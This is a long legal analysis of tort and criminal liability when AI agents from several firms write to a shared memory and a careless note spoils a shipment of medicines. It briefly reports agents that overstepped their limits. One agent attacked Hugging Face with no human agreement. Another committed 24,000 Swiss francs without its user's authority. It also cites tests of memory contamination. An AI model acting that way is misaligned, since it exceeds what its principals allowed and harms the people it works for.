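Alternative liability can make a firm pay for damage it didn't cause. Its supporters reply that the threat of liability gives firms a reason to watch one another before any harm occurs and to produce evidence afterwards. *Unidentified Police Officials*, a law review article about officers whom victims cannot identify, makes the argument about evidence. Under ordinary rules, all the officers can avoid liability if they all stay silent, so the article proposes a form of joint liability to get them to speak.

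Dillbary (2021) argues in *The Case Against Collective Liability* that when a whole group is held liable, members may monitor one another less, and those who know the culprit may keep quiet, lie or agree on a false story.

Suppose A discovers that C's agent used A's note. A owes D $120,000 if this becomes known, but only $60,000 if it doesn't, because A and B then split the damages. Dillbary is right that the guilty firm has a motive to conceal. But A saves only $60,000 by keeping quiet, half of what it would save under the ordinary burden of proof. Alternative liability also gives B a reason to look for the truth that it would otherwise lack. If B found proof, A would have to pay B at least $60,000 to stay silent, which is all A stood to gain. In a two-firm case, then, Dillbary's objection seems weaker than the argument for the rule.

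The objection that group liability punishes the innocent also depends on the kind of group. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats (2023)* discusses people who suffer collective punishment because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time, and who may not know one another. Firms that merely had access to M's store fit that description, but B does not, because its agent carelessly wrote a dangerous note. If C's agent ignored the note, B had some luck. The objection is much stronger against *Ybarra*, under which a nurse who did nothing wrong might have to pay because she could not explain the injury.

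An experiment raises a separate doubt about whether group liability makes people more careful. In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) tested more than 200 people in groups of five. Four members of each group chose between a harmless activity and a more profitable one that wiped out the fifth member's earnings even if only one of them chose it. In the version with liability, those who chose the harmful activity paid equal shares of the fifth member's full compensation. The harmful activity was therefore unprofitable if one or two people chose it but profitable if three or four did.

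The medicines case can have the same structure. Suppose checking its notes would cost each firm $50,000, and failing to check leads to a single loss of $120,000, which the careless firms split equally. If one firm is careless, it saves $50,000 and pays $120,000, so it is $70,000 worse off. If two are careless, each pays $60,000 and is $10,000 worse off. If all three are careless, each pays $40,000 and is $10,000 better off.

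In the experiment's neutral version, very few participants were willing to do harm alone or with one other person, but 92% were willing when two others would join them, and 96% when three would. Most also chose the harmful activity when they did not know what the others would do.

These results give more reason for caution about equal shares than about the hunters' rule. Each participant could cause the whole harm and chose the harmful activity deliberately, which is closer to the fourth version of the medicines case than to the second. The harm also stayed the same however many people joined in, whereas in a shared memory, more careless firms would normally mean more wrong notes and more spoiled shipments.

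### When only M has the logs

The argument that defendants hold the evidence is weaker for shared memory than it looks. In the second version, the missing fact is which note C's agent used. A and B may know what their own agents wrote, but they cannot see what C's agent read. C might have a transcript, and M might have a log of the search. If M alone has the logs, A and B know no more than D about which note was used, and making them liable puts no direct pressure on M to disclose its logs.

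A court could still make A and B pay because they were careless and D was not. The Connecticut judges thought that was reason enough, and it is the more convincing defence of *Summers*. But although it justifies compensating D, it doesn't guarantee that the court will find out which of them caused the harm.

Courts can also order M to produce its logs, even if nobody has sued M. M may be reluctant to help, since A and B are its customers and the logs could expose its own failures, such as a search that dropped the authors' names. D should ask for the logs early, before M deletes them in the ordinary course of business.

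If the logs are gone, D could try an argument from medical cases. *Patient Care* (2013), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, proposes that when a team of doctors injures a patient and the hospital lacks the required records of what each doctor did, the hospital should have to prove that none of them was negligent. M would find this harder to prove than a hospital would, because A and B do not work for it and it may know nothing about how they set up their agents. It would be fairer to count the missing logs against M only on questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had received a warning about the note.

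Even that usually depends on M having destroyed evidence it had a duty to keep. The American Law Institute's draft *Torts Concluding Provisions* has separate sections for destruction of evidence by a party to the case and by a third party. If M never logged which notes its search returned, it hasn't destroyed any evidence, and D would have to show that a reasonable memory operator would have kept such a log.

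## Can liability be divided by market share?

Alternative liability usually fails when a possible culprit is missing from the case, and it can make a firm pay for the whole loss even when there is only a small chance that the firm caused it. Market-share liability deals with both problems by making each company pay in proportion to its sales of the harmful product. American courts created the rule for a single drug and have mostly refused to extend it. A later dispute over gasoline is closer to D's case, because fuel from many refiners had been mixed in the same tanks.

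### A drug with about 200 makers

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in their daughters ten or more years later. Judith Sindell, who had a malignant bladder tumour, sued several makers but could not say which of them had made her mother's pills. Every company used the same formula, pharmacists handed out whatever brand they had in stock, and the makers kept no records of who took their pills.

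The Supreme Court of California decided her case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), by four votes to three. The hunters' rule could not help her, because about 200 companies had made DES and only five of them, or 2.5%, were involved in the appeal. Justice Stanley Mosk, who wrote for the majority, considered the companies' share of sales rather than their number. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES sold to prevent miscarriage. If she proved this and sued them all, there would be only a 10% chance that the actual maker was not among the defendants.

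Under Mosk's rule, the victim has to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker then pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it can prove that it did not make the pills the mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born. Mosk set no minimum for a substantial share, although the law review article he drew on had suggested 75% to 80%. In 1985 the court held that suing a company with 10% of national sales was not enough.

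The rule works best when the same harm happens many times. Suppose a company made 20% of the DES and 1,000 women each suffered $100,000 of damage. The company probably injured about 200 of them, so it ought to pay about $20 million. If it instead pays 20% of every woman's damages, it still pays $20 million, although some of that goes to women it never harmed. D, however, lost only one shipment. If the figure that caused the loss came from B and a court charges A 60% of the damages, later cases won't correct the error unless M's memory keeps causing losses and the same firms keep contributing in the same proportions.

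Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. Mosk replied that careless makers, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost, and that by selling a drug with such delayed effects they had helped make proof impossible. The second reason is weaker in D's case, because medicines spoil within days. If the evidence is missing by then, M's system probably discarded it or never recorded it.

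### Who pays for the missing companies?

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California decided that liability under this rule is several, meaning each company pays only its own share. If the companies in court had 70% of the market, a woman with $100,000 of damage can recover at most $70,000, and less if one of them is bankrupt. Mosk rejected joint and several liability because a company with a tiny market share might have to pay everything merely because it could afford to. He also refused to scale up the shares of the companies in court to total 100%.

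In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), New York's highest court also made liability several, but based it on the risk each company had created for the public at large. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler used each company's share of the national market because Californian courts had spent years trying to work out shares for smaller areas. He accepted that a company's payments would therefore not match the harm it had caused in New York.

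For the same reason, a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy could not avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills in question. Wachtler thought it would be a windfall if a company escaped liability just because its pill had a recognisable shape. Judge Mollen, who dissented on this point, noted that no other state with a similar rule had refused to consider this kind of proof.

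The difference would matter to A if its agent had carelessly written "store at 20°C" but M's permissions had prevented the summariser from reading the note. Under the Californian rule, A would pay nothing if it could prove that the summariser had no access to the note. Under New York's reasoning, A would still owe its share because it had helped to create the general danger.

Wachtler described two other approaches. In Wisconsin, a jury decides how much risk each company created for the victim, and market share is only part of the evidence. Washington first assumes that the companies in court have equal shares, so four companies would each start at 25%. If one proves that its real share was 10% and the other three can't prove theirs, those three pay 30% each. Washington's approach would suit shared memory quite well, because a firm that kept good records of what its agents wrote could reduce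 its bill, while firms without records would pay more.

### The dispute over lead paint

DES pills were all the same, and courts disagree about how far the rule can extend to products that differ. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to apply it to lead paint that had poisoned a child. The house was more than a century old, and over that time some paint makers had gone out of business. Some of the companies in the case had not existed when the house was painted. The paints also contained different lead compounds in different amounts, so a company's sales were a poor measure of the danger it had created.

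Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). Steven Thomas had suffered lead poisoning as a child in old houses in Milwaukee. The court let him sue the makers of white lead carbonate, a paint pigment, under Wisconsin's risk-based rule, although their formulas were not identical. The state legislature sharply restricted such claims in 2011.

The entries in M's memory vary far more than paint. Two notes that give the same wrong temperature for the same injection are interchangeable for D's purposes, whoever wrote them, but a correct note about packaging is not, even if it is just as long. Pennsylvania's reasoning would therefore probably rule out dividing liability based on everything a firm had written. Under Wisconsin's approach, a jury could assign most of the responsibility to the firm that wrote the wrong temperature and little or none to the firm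 that described the packaging.

### Fuel from many refiners in one tank

The closest precedent for merged notes comes from lawsuits over MTBE, a gasoline additive that spreads easily through groundwater. Gasoline had leaked from underground tanks on Long Island, and a water authority there found MTBE in more than 150 of its nearly 500 active wells. It sued almost 50 refiners and other defendants. As Judge Shira Scheindlin explained in *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether ("MTBE") Products Liability Litigation* (2008), the water authority often could not tell which tank had leaked. Even when it could identify the tank, nobody could tell who had refined its fuel.

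Most of the gasoline came through a pipeline that runs from the Gulf of Mexico to New York Harbor. A refiner could take out as much fuel at the other end as it had put in, but it was not the same fuel. The gasoline mixed again in storage tanks at the harbor and on Long Island before trucks took it to about 600 filling stations. MTBE carries no chemical signature that identifies its maker.

The water authority argued that it could meet the ordinary test of causation because every refiner had contributed to every leak. Scheindlin disagreed, because there were so many refiners that, according to the defendants' expert, no gallon would have contained gasoline from all of them. But she considered it unjust to let them all escape liability just because nobody could separate the mixed gasoline.

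She had therefore developed the "commingled product" theory. A claimant must prove that the products of many refiners were completely mixed at the time and place of the harm, and that the mixture caused the harm. Each refiner then counts as a cause unless it proves that its own product could not have been in the mixture. Scheindlin considered this closer to ordinary causation than market-share liability is. When a woman is harmed by pills her mother took from one maker, market-share liability also charges companies that did not cause her injury. With mixed gasoline, many of the refiners that pay, perhaps most, did contribute to the harm.

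The refiner Giant could clear itself of liability for contamination before May 2002, when it began operating, but it could still be liable for a well that opened in 2004. Two other companies argued that they had supplied only a tiny part of the gasoline. Scheindlin refused to dismiss the claims against them and said that a small contribution should mean smaller damages. She also let the claims proceed against two companies that made only the additive and never sold gasoline.

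The water authority could sue the refiners even if it also identified the filling station whose tank had leaked. Scheindlin had earlier taken a stricter view, but she now reasoned that selling a dangerous product and failing to prevent a leak are separate wrongs. That reasoning would help D, because C's mistake in acting on the summary would not excuse A or B for the notes that went into it.

In a 2009 order, Scheindlin decided that liability under the theory is several. Exxon, the refiner concerned, had to prove a reasonable basis for dividing the damage. That could help D, who has none of the records that would show what each firm contributed.

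No appeals court has fully tested the commingled product theory. New York City won $104.69 million from Exxon over contaminated wells in Queens, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the judgment in *In re MTBE* (2013). But the jury had found Exxon liable under the ordinary rules of causation, so the court did not need to rule on the theory. Experts had testified that Exxon's gasoline reached every filling station in Queens, that Exxon supplied about 25% of the gasoline sold there, and that leaks were routine. The Second Circuit allowed the jury to use the 25% as evidence of how much Exxon had contributed, but market share alone did not make Exxon liable.

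D could use contribution figures in the same way. If A wrote 60% of the material in the summary, that is some evidence that A contributed to the error, but it is not enough by itself. The evidence is stronger if A's agent often left out the form of a drug.

Gallons of gasoline with the same amount of MTBE do about the same damage, so the volume a refiner supplied is a fair guide to its share of the harm. The amount a firm contributed to a merged note is a poor guide, because a single number can do all the damage. Market-share liability fits best if several firms wrote 20°C and M's summariser combined their entries. If B wrote only correct entries, it resembles a refiner whose gasoline contained no MTBE, and it should be able to clear itself by producing those entries. It needs the old store to do that, and M may not have kept a copy.

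Like the pipeline company, M mixes what others supply. However, the pipeline delivers the gasoline much as it received it, whereas a summariser writes new sentences. If all the entries were correct and the summariser produced the wrong temperature, D would have no good reason under the commingled product theory to hold A, B or C liable for what they wrote. D would have to sue M for ordinary negligence.

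### Liability for adding to a risk

English courts have no market-share rule, but they have sometimes held a defendant liable for increasing a risk. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, after more than one employer had carelessly exposed them to it. Medical experts could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so every claim would have failed under the ordinary burden of proof. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let the workers win by proving that an employer had materially increased their risk of the disease.

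In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the same court decided that each employer owed only a share of the damages, based on how much it had added to the risk. That would depend mainly on the length and intensity of the exposure. One of the workers had also been exposed to asbestos while self-employed. His family could still recover damages, but not for that part of the risk.

Parliament reversed the result in *Barker* within three months, but only for mesothelioma. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, a person liable in such a case is liable for the whole damage and can seek contributions from others. A court that extended *Fairchild* to merged notes would therefore presumably follow *Barker* and divide the loss.

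That could still help D when alternative liability would not, as in the earlier example where A was careless but B had innocently copied a misprint. A could owe $60,000 under *Barker* if the two notes created equal risks, but would owe the full $120,000 under a rule like section 3.

English judges would probably hesitate to go this far. They have treated *Fairchild* as an exception for cases where science cannot identify the cause, and mainly applied it to disease. No employer could have recorded which asbestos fibre would cause a cancer, but M could have recorded which entries its summariser used. A would argue that D merely lacks ordinary evidence. D could reply that no expert can recover the evidence once the system has discarded it, and that D had no control over what the system kept.

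The risks would also have to be similar. Two notes with the same wrong temperature would probably be similar enough, but a wrong note and a broken thermostat probably would not, even though either could have spoiled the medicines.

### What each firm would owe

In the third version of the medicines case, 60% of the material in M's summary came from A, 30% from B and 10% from C. If a court divided the $120,000 in the same proportions, A would owe $72,000, B $36,000 and C $12,000. Under several liability, D would lose $12,000 if C could not pay, or $72,000 if A could not pay. Under joint and several liability, the other firms would bear the shortfall.

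As a bailee, C might owe D the whole $120,000, no matter how little it contributed to the summary. How liability is divided therefore matters most to D when C has no money or C's contract limits what it owes.

The calculation also leaves out M, which contributed no material but chose to run the summariser. If a court held M 25% responsible, M would owe $30,000. If the remaining $90,000 were divided in the original proportions, A would owe $54,000, B $27,000 and C $9,000.

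American courts do not always require exact shares. In *Burlington Northern* (2009), a case about cleaning up polluted land, the US Supreme Court accepted a reasoned estimate of how much pollution the railway companies had contributed, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009). The government could not recover the substantial remaining share. The trial judge had multiplied three figures: the companies' 19% of the land, 45% of the time, and the 66% of the pollution that came from chemicals found on their part of the site. The result was about 6%, which he raised to 9% to allow for error.

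Even a rough estimate needs a sound basis, though. When the oil company Citgo tried to settle an MTBE case, the claimants said they had considered its market share and the number of sites linked to it. Steptoe's *Judge Scheindlin Rejects Proposed Settlement of Water Contamination Suit Against Citgo* quotes the judge as calling these reasonable factors. She still refused to approve the settlement, because she could not tell whether it was fair without a reasonable measure of the total damages and of Citgo's share.

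The choice of measure can change the result completely. The figures for A, B and C in the table below are invented, and each row divides the same $120,000 loss.

| What the court counts | Figures for A, B and C | A owes | B owes | C owes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entries written | 600, 300, 100 | $72,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| Times agents retrieved them | 1,400, 400, 200 | $84,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
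| Revenue from agents | $1m, $2m, $7m | $12,000 | $24,000 | $84,000 |
| Expected wrong entries | 6, 12, 6 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Entries are easy to count, but a firm that writes ten short notes will seem to have contributed more than one that puts the same information in a single long note. Firms would also increase their share by posting corrections, which a liability rule should not discourage.

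Counting how often agents retrieved each firm's entries comes closer to measuring causation, since an entry that no agent reads can't mislead one. This requires a log of what agents read as well as what they wrote. The count also depends on how M's search ranks results, and agents may retrieve A's entries most often because those entries are the most reliable.

Revenue is probably the easiest figure to verify and the least useful. Sales were a good measure for DES because most of the pills a company sold would have reached a patient. But nobody buys the notes in M's memory, and C may earn $7 million from its agents without writing anything dangerous. Revenue mostly shows who can afford to pay, and Mosk refused to base liability on ability to pay in *Brown*.

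The number of wrong entries expected from each firm is, in principle, the best of the four measures. For the last row of the table, suppose an auditor estimates that 1% of A's entries are wrong, 4% of B's and 6% of C's. These estimates can be unreliable when the auditor checks few entries. If the auditor checked 50 of C's entries and found three mistakes, the estimate would be 6%, but with two mistakes it would be 4%, and C's bill would fall from $30,000 to about $22,000. An agent that often gets delivery addresses wrong may be very reliable about medicines, so the auditor should check entries of the kind that caused the loss. Shapley values, which calculate how much each participant adds to a joint result, are meant to measure contributions more directly.

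### Are agents that share a model interchangeable?

In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Anat Lior argues that market-share liability suits AI harm when nobody can tell which company is responsible. A few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harm may appear only years later. Lior also expects the rule to encourage companies to document and track their products.

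D's suspects are the firms whose agents wrote to M's memory, and there could be three of them or 200. The small number of large developers would make it easier to bring a substantial share of the model market to court, but the developers' market shares would be no evidence of which firm made the mistake.

Similar models also differ in ways that DES pills did not. In the tests of persistent contamination described earlier, some models were far more susceptible than others. If developers paid damages in proportion to sales, the maker of a resistant model could owe more than the maker of a more susceptible model that sold less. Market-share liability would therefore do little to reward safer design.

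Lior defends the rule on moral grounds, arguing that companies learn from one another's products and work to the same safety standards, so all of them are partly responsible for a flawed product. Mosk rejected a very similar argument in *Sindell* because companies in every industry imitate one another, and holding them liable for that could make each one liable for all its competitors' defective products. He adopted market-share liability because the victims could not identify the maker, and that is a better reason to apply it to AI too.

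A court that adopts California's version of the market-share rule would give developers more reason to keep records than one that adopts New York's. Under California's version, a developer benefits from records that prove its model was not involved, while under New York's, such proof doesn't help a company that took part in the market.

Lior is most persuasive about harm that takes a long time to appear, such as an injury from AI-assisted gene editing. If the injury came to light 15 years later, the developer might have retired the model and the logs might be lost. That case would be much more like *Sindell* than D's is, although the claimant would still have to show that the possible models created similar risks.

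Even if A, B and C all use the same model, their agents may behave very differently. A's might have instructions to keep notes short, B's might have to quote its source, and C's might be able to look up official storage instructions. An expert could test this by giving each agent the supplier's sheet 100 times. If A's agent left out the form of the drug 30 times, B's twice and C's never, it would make no sense to treat them as interchangeable. The experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that behavior depends on more than the model, since filtering what their Slack agent stored prevented most of the contamination without changing the model.

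If all three agents made the same mistake about equally often, the flaw might be in the model. The agents would then be interchangeable for the purposes of market-share liability, but D would not need that doctrine to identify the developer, because the same company supplied the model to all three. D would still have to prove that the developer was liable for the flaw.

Market-share liability would be more useful if one agent switched between models from several developers without recording which it used. Suppose A's agent used one developer's model for half of its notes, another's for 30% and a third's for 20%, and tests showed that all three left out the form of a drug equally often. If the developers were careless, dividing liability among them in those proportions would be reasonable, and much more accurate than dividing it by their national sales. But D would still find it simpler to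 sue A, which chose the models and failed to record which one wrote the note.

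## When are partners liable for each other's agents?

So far, this report has treated A, B and C as separate firms that happened to write to the same memory. If they were working together, each firm could be liable for what the others did, so D may not have to show whose note caused the harm.

Lawyers use similar names for quite different rules. In American civil law, a joint enterprise is a common undertaking whose members are liable for one another's negligence. Liability for concerted action usually requires that the defendant joined in a wrongful act or knowingly helped someone else commit one, but it doesn't require a common undertaking. In England, "joint enterprise" normally refers to a criminal law rule under which a person can be guilty of a crime that someone else physically committed.

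### Running a business together

The usual American test for joint enterprise comes from a comment on section 491 of the second Restatement of Torts. As *Fredrickson v. Kluever* sets out, the members must have an agreement (which can be unspoken), a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose, and an equal right to control the undertaking. The American Law Institute has replaced parts of the second Restatement, but courts have relied on these four elements for decades.

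According to *Easter v. McNabb*, the doctrine is unique to American law and nearly all the cases are about cars. Two traders who share a van and its profits could both be liable when one of them drives it carelessly. Travelling to the same place isn't enough. In *Popejoy v. Steinle*, as summarised by Casebriefs, a woman had a collision on her way to buy a calf for her daughter to raise on the family ranch. Her husband was not liable because the trip had a family purpose but the couple had no shared financial interest in it.

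Some states are less strict. Kansas requires only a "community of interest" and does not limit joint enterprise to business (*Cullip v. Domann*). According to *Stock v. Fife*, a minority of states find a joint enterprise when people merely associate for a common purpose. D would have a better chance in these states than in Texas, where the leading case involved two institutions that had worked together very closely.

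*St. Joseph Hospital v. Wolff* (Texas Supreme Court, 2002) concerned a trainee surgeon from a Houston hospital's programme who was working in Austin when a patient, Stacy Wolff, began to bleed from a surgical wound. He did not alert the senior doctors, and she suffered permanent brain damage. The Houston hospital and an Austin medical foundation ran the programme under a written contract. The hospital appointed the trainees, and the foundation paid its share of their wages while they were in Austin. A jury found that the hospital and the foundation were in a joint enterprise and put the damages at $9.5 million.

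The Texas judges reversed the judgment against the hospital. They found no evidence of a joint enterprise, since the two institutions had no common financial interest. The contract had also left each institution in control of the medical work on its own site. In Texas, firms A and B could therefore sign a data-sharing contract and split M's fees without being liable for each other's agents.

### Joining in somebody else's wrong

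Section 876 of the same Restatement covers concerted action. A person can be liable for acting with someone else under a common design, or for substantially helping or encouraging someone they know is breaching a duty. A person can also be liable for substantially helping to bring about a wrongful result if their own conduct breached a duty. If two drivers agree to race on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, the other can be liable as well, even if neither wanted to hurt anyone.

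In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the leading American case on helpers, a burglar named Bernard Welch killed a doctor, Michael Halberstam, who surprised him in the doctor's home. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, kept his accounts and typed the paperwork for selling stolen goods. She was not at the burglary and had not planned any violence. A federal appeals court still held her liable for the death, because she knew in general that she was part of an illegal business, she had helped it substantially for years, and violence was a foreseeable result of burglary.

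Congress later pointed to this decision as the framework for lawsuits against people who help terrorists, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, arguing that the companies knew the terrorist group Islamic State was using their services and did too little to stop it.

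The judges unanimously rejected the claim. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023) reports that liability for helping requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) adds that courts must weigh knowledge and assistance together, and weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. A Lawfare article criticises the judges for effectively rewriting the standard Congress had chosen. *Taamneh* concerned a terrorism statute, so it does not bind a state court in an ordinary negligence case, but its reasoning draws on common law that state courts also use.

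M would rely heavily on *Taamneh*. If M offers the same storage to everyone, its help to any one firm is slight, and D would need strong evidence that M knew about the particular wrong. M's defense would be weaker if its engineers had built a special connection for a firm they knew was posting false instructions.

English law has a comparable rule. In June 2010, activists from Sea Shepherd, a marine conservation group, disrupted a bluefin tuna operation run by the company Fish & Fish. The company sued the group's British charity, which had raised money and recruited people for the campaign. The UK Supreme Court judges agreed on the test for liability in *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish Limited* (2015). According to the charity's solicitors, Clyde & Co (2015), a defendant must have given more than minimal help as part of a common design to do the acts that constitute the wrong.

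The judges split three to two over the result, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015). The majority held that the trial judge had been entitled to treat the charity's fundraising and recruiting as minimal, so the charity was not liable. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court added that a person who joins in a wrongful act is liable only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful. If A honestly believed that B's note was correct, A would normally lack that knowledge, even if its agent did a lot to spread the note.

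### A memory with owners and a memory for strangers

Suppose A, B and C set up the shared memory themselves and hire M to run it. Each firm has one vote on the rules. They sell access to outsiders and split the profits three ways. This arrangement meets all four elements of the American test, so if A carelessly writes the note that spoils D's medicines, B and C are liable too.

D would gain most in the second version of the medicines case, where there are two careless notes. A member of the enterprise wrote whichever note C's agent used, so D no longer needs the hunters' rule. D can collect $120,000 from any one of the three firms, and if they bear the loss equally, the firm that pays can claim $40,000 from each of the others.

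Joint enterprise helps D less if B's note was an innocent misprint. It makes B liable for A's carelessness, but D must still prove that A's carelessness caused the loss, and there is a 50% chance that the misprint did. D could avoid this problem by arguing that the firms made a careless decision together. If the three firms had voted to accept storage instructions without a linked source, and a proper check would have stopped both notes, the careless vote would have caused the loss whichever note led to it. The vote would also resemble the drivers' agreement to race, so D could sue the firms for concerted action as well.

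The firms would be liable for one another's conduct only within the enterprise. C's failure to check the label happened in C's own warehouse, so A and B could argue that the failure was unrelated to running the memory. If C had a casting vote on every important decision, a strict court might find that the firms did not have an equal right of control.

In England, D could reach a similar result through partnership law. Under the Partnership Act 1890, firms that carry on a business together for profit can be partners without calling themselves that. Each partner is then liable for wrongs that another commits in the ordinary course of the business. Firms with good lawyers will usually avoid this by forming a company to run the memory. D would then have to sue the company, whose shareholders would not normally be liable for its debts. A would still be liable for its own careless note.

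Suppose M runs a public memory that anyone can join for $20 a month. A, B and C have each accepted M's terms of use but have no agreement with one another. A stores delivery times, B stores medicine instructions, and none of them has a vote or a share in M's profits. They have no joint enterprise under the four-part test, and no common design because they never agreed to do anything careless.

A's agent doesn't assist B merely by reading B's note. That would change if A's agent marked the note as "confirmed" without checking it, because that could lead other agents to rely on the mistake. A might then have been careless, but D could sue A directly for its own negligence. To hold A liable for knowingly helping B, D would have to prove that A knew B was breaching a duty.

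A contract with M does not always settle who is liable. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses the lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. According to the US government's complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and empty flats, and the software used this data to recommend prices to all of them. Landlords had to justify departing from a recommendation. In the tenants' lawsuit, a federal court accepted in 2023 that landlords who handed their pricing to a common decision-maker could plausibly have made an unlawful agreement. Dozens of landlords later agreed to settle for about $142 million in total.

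Those settlements do not prove that the landlords had an agreement, and competition law differs from negligence. Competitors break the law just by agreeing on prices, whereas sharing instructions for medicines is useful. But the case suggests that companies can reach an agreement through a common system without messaging one another. D would need evidence that A, B and C each knew the others let their agents obey M's instructions without checks, and that each joined on that understanding. Their use of the same login page would not show this.

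### When an industry controls the risk

A related American rule concerns firms that have no joint business but manage a danger together. In *Hall v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1972), 13 children injured by blasting caps in 12 separate accidents could not identify who had made the caps. They sued six manufacturers, which made up almost the whole American industry, and their trade association.

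The manufacturers had all left warnings off individual caps, and they had left some safety and labelling work to the association. A federal judge, Jack Weinstein, held that this evidence could show that they had jointly controlled the risk. The children had to prove that the cap more likely than not came from one of the six. Each manufacturer would then have to prove that it had not made the cap. The case could go ahead even though some caps might have come from Canada.

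Lawyers call this industry-wide or enterprise liability. Weinstein warned that a rule fair to an industry of five or ten producers might be quite unreasonable for one with countless small producers. The Supreme Court of California refused to apply this theory to DES because so many companies were involved, and few courts have used it since.

It could still apply to some harm from shared memory. Suppose six companies supply nearly all the software for agent memories and let their trade body set the format of search results, and it decides that results need not show an entry's author. An agent then acts on an anonymous note and damages a customer's property, but the software is gone and nobody recorded which of the six supplied it. The customer could argue that the suppliers jointly controlled the risk. D can't make that argument against A, B and C, even though they all followed the same bad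 habit, because they left no safety decisions to a common body and each could have changed its own practice.

### Guilt by association in criminal law

The medicines case involves no obvious crime, since writing a careless note is not normally criminal. Criminal joint enterprise becomes relevant when agents from several firms steal data or break into a computer system, and it requires much more than a civil claim does.

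In *R v Jogee* (2016), Ameen Jogee had urged on a friend who then stabbed a man to death. For about thirty years, English courts had allowed a murder conviction if two people set out to commit one crime and the defendant foresaw that the other might commit murder while doing so. The UK Supreme Court held that this rule was a mistake. It said a helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. Foresight is evidence of intention, sometimes strong evidence, but it is not the same thing. The court set aside Jogee's murder conviction, and a second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

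Under this rule, a manager at A who merely foresaw that A's agent might help B's agent break into an outsider's system would not be guilty of the break-in. To convict, a jury would have to conclude that the manager meant to help. The manager might argue that the agents were supposed to test only B's own system, and written instructions setting that limit would be useful evidence.

American federal law can go further, making a member of a conspiracy guilty of crimes that another member commits to advance it, if those crimes are reasonably foreseeable. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the US Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's convictions for offences his brother Walter committed as part of their conspiracy to evade whiskey taxes, even though Daniel was in prison when Walter committed some of them. Many American states have rejected this rule because it allows someone to be convicted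 of an intentional crime that they only ought to have foreseen.

Suppose managers at A and B agreed to steal a customer list. If B's manager then stole a second list to further the plan, A's manager could be guilty of that theft too under *Pinkerton*. But the rule requires an agreement between people, and it transfers guilt from one conspirator to another. If B's agent took the second list without anyone at B intending it, there may be no person's guilt to transfer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work much as conspirators would, but no person had agreed to the attack.

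### Whose knowledge counts?

When agents coordinate without a human plan, a court has to look elsewhere for knowledge and intention, and could start with the people who set up the agents. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority considered what the programmer of the trading software knew, from when he wrote it until the trades took place.

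That approach worked because the software followed fixed rules. The programmer had chosen the price in advance, so the court could ask why. But nobody at A chose the sentence "store at 20°C" or knew it would go into the memory. A court could still ask what A's staff knew about how often the agent left out essential conditions.

Several employees may each know part of the danger. One person at M might know that entries arrive without sources, while another knows that cold stores act on them automatically. As Mukherjee and Chang note, American courts have sometimes attributed the combined knowledge of different employees to the company. English criminal law has traditionally required one sufficiently senior person with the guilty state of mind. D cannot use either approach to combine what A's staff knew with what B's staff knew, unless the two firms had shared the information or formed an enterprise.

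The information may also exist only in an agent's records. Suppose A's agent wrote in its working notes that the 20°C figure applied only to tablets, then left this out of the shared memory. If an employee had read those notes, A would probably count as knowing about the omission. If nobody read them, they are still good evidence that A could have discovered the problem. That might be enough for negligence, but unread notes alone don't show that A knowingly helped somebody else's wrong.

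However, a firm cannot protect itself by choosing not to find out. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who switched off the agent's warnings after seeing several about false instructions could meet that test, while one who never set up warnings might only have been careless.

### Can an agent's behaviour stand in for intention?

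Three recent proposals try to determine a person's responsibility from an agent's behaviour. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared action. On this account, two people carrying a sofa downstairs are acting together if each intends that they carry it together and their plans fit, with one taking the top end and the other the bottom. They must also adjust to each other's movements, keep going as long as the other does, and both know all this. Yao uses these conditions to locate the point at which an agent departed from what its user had authorised, but does not claim that AI systems can fully meet them.

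In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the aim but not this method. Yao compares the user to somebody who hires an independent contractor and lets the contractor decide how to do the work. Such a user would normally not be liable for the method the agent chose, but the developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent make large commitments without asking.

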